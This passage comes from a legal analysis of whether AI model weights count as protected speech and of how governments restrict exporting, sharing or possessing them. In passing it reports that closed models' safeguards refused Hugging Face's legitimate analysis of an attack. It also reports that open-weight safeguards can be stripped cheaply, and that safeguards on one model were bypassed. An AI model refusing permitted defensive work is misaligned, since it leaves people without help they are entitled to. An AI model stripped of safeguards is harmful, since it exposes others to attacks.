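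That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Ninth Circuit left object code undecided and the Second Circuit held two years later, in Corley's case, that object code can be speech. Rozenshtein makes a similar mistake when he writes that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression. If weights are like object code, a developer in New York can cite the Second Circuit's ruling as precedent. Mark and Scher themselves advise lawmakers to assume that courts will protect AI models strongly, and to write laws that would survive that protection.

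### Weights as a collection of speech

The lawyer Michel Paradis reaches almost the opposite conclusion about which part of a model is speech. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he classes the algorithms as instructions, which courts let governments regulate under intermediate scrutiny. He treats the weights as data, which in a language model represent a huge collection of human writing.

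Paradis begins with the training texts, which are speech. Developers choose which texts to include and how much influence each should have, and he regards those choices as editorial judgment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis sees no reason why turning the collection into numbers should remove its protection. For example, he says a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC. He limits the argument to language models and assumes that a model of protein folding gets whatever protection scientific data gets.

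The weakest step in the argument from editorial selection is the one from the collection of training texts to the weights. Readers of a newspaper see the articles its editor selected, but a weight file does not show anyone the training texts, except for passages the model has memorized. Developers of the leading models also gather text on almost every subject to make the models useful to almost everyone, which is hard to describe as taking an editorial position. The argument works better for a small model whose maker chose the texts to express an outlook, such as a political party's chatbot.

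Paradis also concludes too quickly that strict scrutiny applies. In Corley's case, the court treated source code as speech but applied intermediate scrutiny because the government was restricting what DeCSS did. A law could likewise restrict weights because of what they do.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, that weights are closer to a complex database than to code (CDT, 2024). It conceded that people cannot read weights directly and that courts might find this important. But it called weights "arguably more expressive than encryption software code" because they reflect the language or images in the training data and because users can draw on that material by running the model.

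### Whether it matters that people cannot read weights

Speech can be protected even when people can't read it directly, which answers the objection that weights look like gibberish. In the Second Circuit's example, a novel written in ones and zeros would be protected even though few people could read it. Paradis adds that nearly all electronic speech is unreadable until software decodes it. Nobody can see a photograph by looking at the bytes of the image file.

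Comparing weights to a file that encodes a novel or a photograph does not answer the objection that nobody put a message in the weights. Decoding such a file gives back what a person wrote or photographed. Running a model produces new text that depends on the user's question, and the developer may never have thought about the subject. Paradis points out that music is protected although it has no definite meaning, but a composer still chooses the notes and wants people to hear them.

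People can read some models' weights, so the claim that nobody can is also too strong. Anyone can see from the toy spam filter's two weights that exclamation marks count against a message. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, have also worked out what weights do in small neural networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. They found that it converted each number into an angle and combined the angles using trigonometry, and they could see parts of this method in the weights.

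Large models are much harder to understand. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic identified millions of internal patterns in one of the company's models, including one associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. They found the patterns by running the model and recording its activity, not by reading the weights alone. Salib and his colleagues write that experts needed months even to begin understanding a medium-sized model.

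Better interpretability would not by itself turn weights into speech, just as an engine is still a machine even though an engineer can learn how it works by taking it apart. The research matters more because it shows that some people exchange weights to communicate. A researcher may publish a model with a hidden flaw and challenge others to find it, or release the weights behind a paper so that readers can check its claims. These uses resemble the use of source code in Bernstein's case. The claim to protection is weaker when a company posts the same file so that customers can run a chatbot. A court that followed this reasoning would protect some exchanges of weights without deciding that all weights are speech.

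### Whether users have a right to the model's answers

The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information, as the Supreme Court said in *Stanley*. The speaker does not need to have rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law burdened the people who wanted to read it. A user could therefore claim a right to a model's answers without claiming that the model has rights.

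Atkinson and his co-authors reply that the right to receive speech applies only when there is speech to receive. They argue that a person wrote the foreign propaganda, but a model doesn't intend to communicate anything. They cite a 1983 appeals court decision in which the judges refused to consider whether a city had violated the freedom of speech of Blackie, a cat whose owners charged the public to hear him talk. Mark and Scher agree that a model is unlikely to have speech rights, but they expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce.

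In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida considered whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking with a chatbot on Character.AI, the company's service for conversations with fictional characters. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims, partly because its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote.

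In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company had not adequately explained why words put together by a language model should qualify. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. This preliminary ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts.

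Even if a model's answers are speech, users may not have a right to the weights. Rozenshtein compares a model to a video game, which the government cannot ban even if nobody regards the game's object code as speech. But he argues that most people use models through a company's servers and never need the file. That is true, but a hosted model is not a complete substitute, because the company can record questions, refuse to discuss a subject or withdraw the model, and researchers cannot examine weights that stay on its servers. The users' argument would be strongest against a law that left them no lawful way to use any comparable model.

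### Files for printing guns

The closest court decisions concern files for 3D-printing guns. Both these files and weight files do nothing until other software reads them, and governments worry about what people will do with the result.

In 2013, the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department made the company remove them under export rules like those Bernstein had fought. It sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, but a Texas judge refused in 2015 and the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal in 2016. The appeals court relied on the risk to national security and did not decide whether the files were speech. The federal government settled in 2018.

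New Jersey then acted against the company itself, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. Since November 2018 it has been a crime to distribute digital models that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. A companion provision bans printing guns without a licence. Neither provision makes it a crime to keep a file, so a resident with an old copy of the Liberator on a drive does not violate them.

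Some foreign laws, which don't have to comply with the First Amendment, punish possession of digital files. In 2015, New South Wales, Australia, made it an offence to possess digital blueprints for printing guns, with a maximum sentence of fourteen years. In 2023, Canada made it an offence to possess such files for the purpose of making guns or trafficking in them.

Defense Distributed challenged the New Jersey law, arguing that all computer code is speech. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously ruled against Defense Distributed. Judge Krause wrote for the court that code can be speech, but that the First Amendment does not protect purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas.

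Krause rejected the comparison between code and a musical score because nobody uses a score for a purely functional purpose. She found aeronautical charts a closer match. An earlier court had suggested that such a chart is a product people rely on, like a compass, whereas a book about mushrooms is pure expression. She also rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment covers its files simply because they contain information.

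The Third Circuit listed five things for a court to consider. The table applies them to a weight file.

| What the court considers | For treating weights as speech | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature of the file | A language model's weights derive from human writing | Nobody wrote the numbers, and people can read few of them |
| How people use it | Researchers study it | Most people who download it run it |
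| Who is communicating with whom | One researcher sends it to another | A website supplies it to anyone with a suitable computer |
| Purpose | To support a scientific claim or protest against a law | To supply a working tool |
| What it communicates | How the model works, and perhaps its maker's choices | No particular message |

The judges did not apply the list to the gun files. In its complaint, the company named several file formats and asserted that every file had artistic and political value, but it did not explain what the files contained or how people used them. When the trial judge gave it a chance to add these details, it declined. An AI developer challenging a ban on posting weights in these states would therefore need to describe who studies the weights and what they learn from them.

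The ruling was a significant victory for the state, as Knapp (2026) says in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, but the court left open whether a better-prepared challenge could succeed. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, because the court accepted that some code qualifies.

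The Third Circuit did reject Defense Distributed's argument that the words "may be used" were too vague because one programmer can use a file that is useless to another. Krause answered that the law covers only a narrow class of digital models, and that a jury can decide, as a question of fact, whether one of them can program a printer to make a gun. A law against weights that "may be used" to make a biological weapon would be harder to defend against a vagueness challenge. A general model might help an expert and be useless to a beginner, or the reverse, so the user's skill would matter again.

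The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with further signs of expression. In September, the Court told New Jersey's attorney general to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026), but the Court may still decline to hear the case. If it hears the case and adopts the Sixth Circuit's broader view of code, developers will have a better argument for protecting weights, though they will still have to show that weights resemble source code.

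### How a ban on sharing weights would fare

Suppose Congress banned posting the weights of any model that tests had shown could give a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon. The outcome of a free-speech challenge would depend on how the court classified the weights and the law. The table compares that ban with a ban on privately keeping the same weights.

| How a court classifies the weights and the ban | Ban on sharing | Ban on private possession |
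|---|---|---|
| The weights are not speech | Almost certainly valid | Almost certainly valid |
| The weights are speech and the ban is content-neutral | Probably valid, if narrow and based on good evidence | Doubtful, especially for copies at home |
| The weights are speech and the ban is content-based | Probably invalid, unless the danger is very well proved | Very probably invalid |

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would easily show a substantial interest. Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted interests as ordinary as highway safety and saving energy. The government would also have to show that the danger is "real, not merely conjectural", a standard the Supreme Court set in a 1994 case about cable television. Test results for particular models would help meet that standard. A ban on every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would be harder to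 justify, because it would cover models with no dangerous ability.

The developer could still publish papers and training code and offer access to the model through its own servers. That would help the government show that the ban did not restrict much more speech than necessary. The government could also cite *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the federal appeals court in Washington applied intermediate scrutiny to section 1201 and ruled for the government. The court did so even though the government had conceded that code is expressive if someone writes it for other people to read.

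Some people might post weights as a protest against AI regulation. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply to these posts, but expects the government to win under intermediate scrutiny if its reasons for restricting them are unrelated to their message. Corley lost even though he presented his links to DeCSS as a protest.

The government's main difficulty would be showing that the ban is content-neutral. DeCSS decrypted a film without explaining anything to the user, but a language model helps someone make a pathogen by giving them information, and officials would identify such a model by reading its answers. Mark and Scher admit that a court might treat that test as content-based. A ban on models that can break into computers without human help would be easier to defend as neutral, because the harm would come from what the software does rather than from what the user learns.

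If strict scrutiny applied, Mark and Scher would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American group from training designated terrorist organizations, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. The government can therefore win on national security grounds even when a court applies a demanding free-speech test. But the Court stressed that the law left people free to speak as long as they did not coordinate with the terrorist organizations, and a developer who posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with anyone. *Holder* would support a ban on giving weights to a terrorist group much better than a ban on publishing them.

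The government would also have to explain why less restrictive measures would not work. CDT suggests protecting the laboratories that an attacker would need, which would burden no speech. A court might ask what the ban achieved if foreign developers continued to publish equally capable models.

A licensing system would raise the additional problem of prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required such systems to include procedural safeguards. CDT and Mark and Scher describe what these would mean for model releases:

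- clear and objective standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a short deadline for the decision;
- prompt review by a court;
- a duty on the government to justify any refusal.

Mark and Scher think that a content-neutral system might not need all of these safeguards. Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. This is sensible because lawmakers cannot know which view a court will take, and a court could strike down the whole system over a missing safeguard. Deadlines would be the hardest safeguard to provide, since testing a new model thoroughly may take longer than a court would let an official delay publication.

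The government might instead ask a judge to stop a single release. It would then have to meet the standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which it failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take that standard to require "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information. A judge might likewise stop a developer from posting dangerous weights, but the order would lose its purpose once somebody else had posted them.

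### Why a ban on private possession is harder to defend

If the First Amendment covers model weights at all, possessing them is harder to punish than sharing them. If a court regards weights purely as a tool, a possession ban raises fewer free-speech problems than a ban on sharing, because a person who keeps a file on a drive is not communicating with anyone. The ban is then no more suspect than a law against possessing burglar tools.

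One reason is that keeping a file harms nobody unless the holder takes a further step, such as running the model to plan an attack or passing the file on. Someone who posts the file, by contrast, has already given it to strangers and cannot get it back. Because the government can punish the holder's further steps instead, a court applying intermediate scrutiny could find that a possession ban restricts substantially more speech than necessary.

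A possession ban also leaves people with fewer alternatives than a distribution ban does. Under a distribution ban, researchers can still study weights and publish their findings, but a possession ban would prevent the study itself unless the developer grants access. It would also apply to someone who keeps a model at home to ask privately about an illness or a political idea. *Stanley* protects that kind of private inquiry in the home, at least for films and books. The Court rejected Georgia's argument that it needed to ban possession because distribution is hard to prove, and a government would probably make the same argument about weights.

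*Osborne* is only limited support for the government's position, because a general model's weights usually do not record a crime against a child, and someone who downloads a free copy does not pay anyone to commit one.

The government's best argument would come from Kaplan's comparison of DeCSS to a contagious disease. Any private copy could be used to make new public ones, and a ban on sharing does not remove the copies people already have. People can also run a downloaded model unnoticed, so the authorities may learn of misuse only after an attack. If a leaked model made it much easier to start a pandemic, a court might accept that punishing misuse afterwards was not enough. The government would still need evidence that removing copies from people in the United States would reduce the danger, even though people abroad would keep theirs.

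Some narrower bans would be legally safer. *Stanley* protects people at home, so a law limited to companies and data centres would avoid the strongest privacy objection. A ban on knowingly holding stolen weights would protect the owner's property regardless of what the model outputs. The California court gave a similar reason for treating the order against Bunner as content-neutral. A law like Canada's on gun files, which punishes people who hold a file for a criminal purpose, would not affect researchers and ordinary users. However, prosecutors would have to prove that purpose, and the law would not cover a careless holder whose copy somebody else might steal.

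## How governments have restricted weights so far

In early December 2026, no federal law or order specifically barred private persons in the United States from keeping a published weight file because of what the model could do. The government had restricted exports of weights, foreigners' access to two models, and the software on its own agencies' computers. Britain has gone further than any of these measures by making it an offence to possess models made to create child sexual abuse images.

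| Measure | Act it regulates | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule of January 2025 | Sending unpublished weights abroad or to certain foreigners | Exporters | Never enforced, repealed in November 2026 |
| US directive of June 2026 | Giving foreigners access to two models | Anthropic | Access restored on 1 July 2026 |
| US order on DeepSeek | Buying the company's products or keeping them on government systems | Federal civilian agencies | In force |
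| China's draft export list | Exporting 23 kinds of AI technology | Exporters in China | Draft |
| Senator Hawley's bill of 2025 | Importing Chinese AI, among other dealings with China | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Developing advanced AI | Developers | Discussion draft |

### An export category for weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology that people may need a licence to send abroad. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau added an entry for the weights of advanced AI models, ECCN 4E091.

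The entry covered any value a model learns in training, if the training took at least 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. A computer doing a trillion per second would need about three million years to reach that number. The total included operations used for later fine-tuning but not for collecting the training data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes computing power as a reasonable proxy for ability. The bureau saw no use in a lower threshold, because models trained with fewer operations were already on computers all over the world.

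Anyone exporting such weights needed a licence, whatever the destination. The bureau would normally approve applications to export to the United Kingdom, Japan, Taiwan and fifteen other partners, and normally refuse applications for other destinations. However, companies based in the United States or those partner countries could export to most destinations without a licence if the recipient had taken specified security measures. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export law. A model remained controlled after it was fine-tuned or quantized.

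The bureau said it was so strict because a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's abilities permanently, and because further copying would be hard to stop after one leak.

It nevertheless left three kinds of weights alone:

- weights that somebody had already published;
- published weights that a user had trained further, up to a limit;
- unpublished weights of models that took less training than it would take to match the best published model.

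Because of the last exclusion, the threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved. If it took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model as capable as the best published one, a company could have exported a secret model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations without a licence. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one available free. The limit on further training would also have risen, because it was either 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. In this example, a user could have added up to 10²⁶ operations.

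Because the bureau excluded published weights, a developer needed a licence to send a secret weight file to one company in India, but not to post the same file for the whole world. The bureau defended the exclusion by saying that it knew of no open-weight model at the time trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that it judged the best ones less powerful than the best closed models. It also pointed to small research groups that studied the safety of open-weight models and small companies that built translation software on them. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and promised to keep watching.

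A person did not need a licence to keep a controlled file in the United States. They would have needed one to email the file abroad, carry it out of the country on a laptop or, in some cases, share it with a foreign national in the United States.

A general provision of the export regulations comes closer to punishing possession. It forbids people from storing, concealing or using a controlled item when they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. While the weights rule was in place, a person who stored a copy knowing that a thief had sent it abroad could have violated this provision without exporting anything. Like the offences on stolen trade secrets, the provision depends on another person's wrong and the holder's knowledge of it. It would not have covered someone who downloaded published weights, because the export rules did not control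 published weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the weights rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. The department had "announced" a repeal in one version of its press release and "initiated" one in another, but it had not yet taken the steps needed to complete it. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

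The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally removed ECCN 4E091 from the list. A briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirms the removal. The new rule requires chip exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This could make it harder for those companies to train or run large models, but it does not restrict who may hold the weights.

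### The directive that shut down two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export law, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The directive stated that the company needed a licence to export its model Claude Mythos 5 and the public version, Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Export regulations let the department impose such a requirement by notifying one company, without first publishing a general rule.

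Anthropic could not check every user's nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for all its customers, including Americans, whom the directive did not cover. It restored the models on 1 July.

No weights had left the company, which ran both models on its own servers. The directive therefore treated using a hosted model as an export, and lawyers disagreed about whether it was one. The January 2025 rule had instead restricted the weights themselves. It put no new limits on using a model over the internet, because the bureau wanted people abroad to benefit from American models without holding the weights.

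Critics described the government's action as licensing. An executive order earlier in June had set up what it called a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the president could not create a permit system by order without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

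But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the directive had produced the worst kind of licensing system. The government had acted after the release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, apparently because Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards. The article added that officials were already on bad terms with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

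Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that two weeks later OpenAI confirmed it would, under government pressure, first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organizations that federal officials had vetted. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also concluded that the government was now licensing models in practice.

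The directive to Anthropic was a licence requirement in the ordinary sense, since it forbade an act unless officials permitted it. But it covered only exports of two models, and OpenAI's delay came from pressure rather than a published legal order. The critics are right that a developer now has strong reasons to get the government's agreement before releasing a leading model. It also depends on the government for export licences and often wants government contracts.

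That kind of pressure would not work on private holders of a weight file. Officials can call the head of OpenAI, but they do not know who has downloaded an open-weight model, and most of those people want nothing from the Commerce Department. A developer also could not switch off a published model the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. To act against the holders, the government would need a law that applied to them.

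### The calls to ban Chinese open-weight models

The United States has come closest to such a law in an argument over Chinese models. The argument became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Independent testers ranked Kimi K3 among the three best models in the world.

White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) also cites a source close to the administration, quoted by Axios, who said that leading American AI companies or their allies lobbied every three to five months for a ban on open-weight models. A single anonymous source is weak evidence for that claim, and OpenAI soon signed a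 public letter against prohibition.

Even distillation's importance was in dispute. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that it could not explain away Kimi K3's performance.

The Entity List would have been a poor way to keep the weights out of the country. It bars anyone from sending controlled American goods or technology to the foreign organizations it names without a licence, but it doesn't restrict what Americans get from them. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, was already on the list when the American company Hugging Face used its open-weight model GLM 5.2 that July. The administration was also reluctant to add more names. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of officials from several departments had approved listing DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms, but the White House held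 off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Uren argues that an outright ban makes no sense, citing Hugging Face's use of the Chinese model GLM 5.2 after OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. No sensitive data left the company. However, Uren also expects open-weight models to be capable of similar attacks before long.

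On 24 July more than two hundred companies and organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They admitted that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that the right response "is not to prohibit open weights", because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and closed models can also fail or be broken into. They also asked policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft.

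Many of these companies have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and smaller signatories build products on models they could not afford to train. This interest does not refute their argument about defence, which the Hugging Face case supports. The letter is about open weights in general, so a signatory could consistently support restrictions on Chinese ones. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but that does not mean it has asked for a ban.

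### The House report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party took a harsher view of Chinese models on 20 November, after seven months investigating why American companies use them. The committees had asked for documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that the models are widely used because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones.

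The committees compared the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the two companies' network equipment for years after a congressional warning, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think weights would be harder to remove than radio equipment. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and customers may never learn where it came from.

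The committees' strongest evidence concerns hacking. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If the comparison is right, keeping the American weights private delayed public access to this ability by only about five months. The committees add that a user can remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

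They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open-weight models, but it is weaker evidence for an American possession ban. An attacker willing to break into a bank would be unlikely to delete a weight file because a law required it, and one working abroad would not be subject to that law.

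The committees grouped their recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction from American models, and setting durable rules with allies. A ban on holding Chinese weights is not among the headings. The heading "Know What Is Running" suggests that the committees wanted to find the models before deciding what else to do about them.

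### Removing DeepSeek from government computers

The federal government has gone further with its own computers. An order from the Department of Homeland Security, dated 24 July and published on 20 October 2026, requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. The order is based on a 2018 law about the security of government supply chains, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products if they were developed using DeepSeek's technology. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to national security systems.

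An agency that keeps a DeepSeek model on its servers therefore breaks the order even if nobody runs it. This is the closest thing the United States has to a rule against holding weights, but the government issued it as the owner of the computers. An employer can likewise forbid software on office laptops without making it a crime to own the software. The order does not affect private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

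*DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) lists the department's reasons for the ban: the sending of data to servers in China, possible malware and the general risk to federal systems. The sending of data to China is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, but it does not apply to weights that an agency runs on its own machines with no outside connection. Such a model could still have hidden flaws. China objected to the order, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

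*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the US government was relying on limits on its own purchases, technical defences and support for American competitors. The government had not imposed a general ban or put any developer on the Entity List for distillation. There was still no general ban in early December.

### China's draft export list

China may do more than the United States to limit the supply of Chinese weights. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to foreigners using it through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers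 would be exempt.

The withdrawn American rule had nearly the same scope as China's draft. Both were written to control exports of unpublished technology, and neither covered online access or published files. But the American rule let a developer publish new weights without a licence, whereas China's draft provides a simplified licensing process for open-source exports, so a Chinese developer might have to apply before posting its next model. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

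The draft imposes duties on the exporter, so it would change nothing for an American who already has Kimi K3's public weights. The Chinese government could stop Moonshot from publishing more weights, but it could not make it illegal to possess an existing copy in the United States.

### What the American bills would forbid

The bill that comes closest to restricting private users is the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's first major success. It would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China. It would also bar Americans from exporting AI technology to China, doing AI research there, and financing Chinese AI companies. The penalties come from export law, which allows up to twenty years in prison for willful violations. Congress has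 not passed the bill.

The bill forbids importing but does not mention possession. News stories warned that Americans could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek, which is a plausible reading because a download from a server in China brings the file into the country. The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment, so someone who downloaded a model before then would not have broken it. Neither would someone who copied the file from a friend's drive in the same town. It is less clear whether downloading Chinese weights from an American server counts as importing, since the file may have crossed the border months earlier, when someone else uploaded it.

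A prosecutor would thus need evidence of how the file got onto a laptop, beyond the fact that it was there. DirecTV had a similar problem when it tried to prove that people who bought decoders had also used them. A host like Hugging Face would be at greater legal risk than its users, because it keeps records of uploads and would regularly bring in new Chinese models.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is broader. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. A ban on building or running such systems would not affect someone who only stores a model's weights. A private holder would be at risk only if the law also banned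 possession and the precursor traits covered models that people can already download. Casar's narrower priority for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI, concerns an activity rather than the storage of a file.

Three other proposals focus on developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could require limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. It would also make developers liable when a model takes unintended actions that harm others. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. For open weights, this requirement would raise the problem of prior restraint.

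These duties fall on the company that trains or releases the model. They could prevent a dangerous weight file from becoming public, but they are not designed to make anyone delete a copy. The government could punish a developer that released weights in breach of the MONITOR Act, while people who had downloaded the file would face no penalty for keeping it unless Congress added one.

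## Writing a possession ban and judging whether it would work

Congress could make it a crime to keep a weight file, but it would first have to decide which files to ban and which holders to punish. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The hypothetical statute below shows one form such a ban could take.

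1. The Commerce Department may list a model if published tests show that it gives a person without scientific training serious help in making a weapon that could start a pandemic. Testers may first spend up to $10,000 on removing the model's safeguards. "Covered weights" are the weights of a listed model, and any weights that somebody made from them and that keep this ability.
2. Nobody may possess covered weights, run them, or host them for others. The maximum sentence is one year in prison for private possession or use and five years for anyone who acts in the course of a business or supplies other people.
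3. Nobody may possess weights that somebody stole from their developer, whether or not the model is on the list. The maximum sentence is five years.
4. Prosecutors must prove that the accused knew which model the file came from and knew that it was on the list. Under clause 3, they must prove that the accused knew of the theft.
5. Registered researchers, security testers and evaluators may hold covered weights on secure machines. Hosts are not liable for automatic copies, or for customers' files, until they learn what the files contain.
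6. Anyone who had covered weights before the listing has 180 days to delete them or register.

The president probably could not impose this ban by emergency order. The main emergency-powers statute exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). An agency could not easily impose the ban under an old law either. In 2018 the government tried to ban bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, by reinterpreting a machine-gun statute. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in 2024. Mark and Scher conclude that agencies would need new legislation to control model releases, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path.

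Congress would also have to show that its power over interstate commerce extends to a file on someone's own computer. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on having guns near schools because having a gun there was not economic activity. But ten years later it allowed Congress to ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own use, because home supplies affect the national market. Free model weights compete with paid services across the country, so the draft ban would probably pass this test.

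### Which weights to ban

Clause 1 combines a list with a test of ability, because each of the simpler definitions fails on its own.

| Definition | Whom it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Listed hash | Almost nobody | Any altered copy |
| Training compute | Holders of large but harmless models | Dangerous models that took less computing to train |
| Measured ability | People who can't tell what their file can do | Abilities nobody has tested for |
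| Purpose | Few people, if the wording is clear | General-purpose models |
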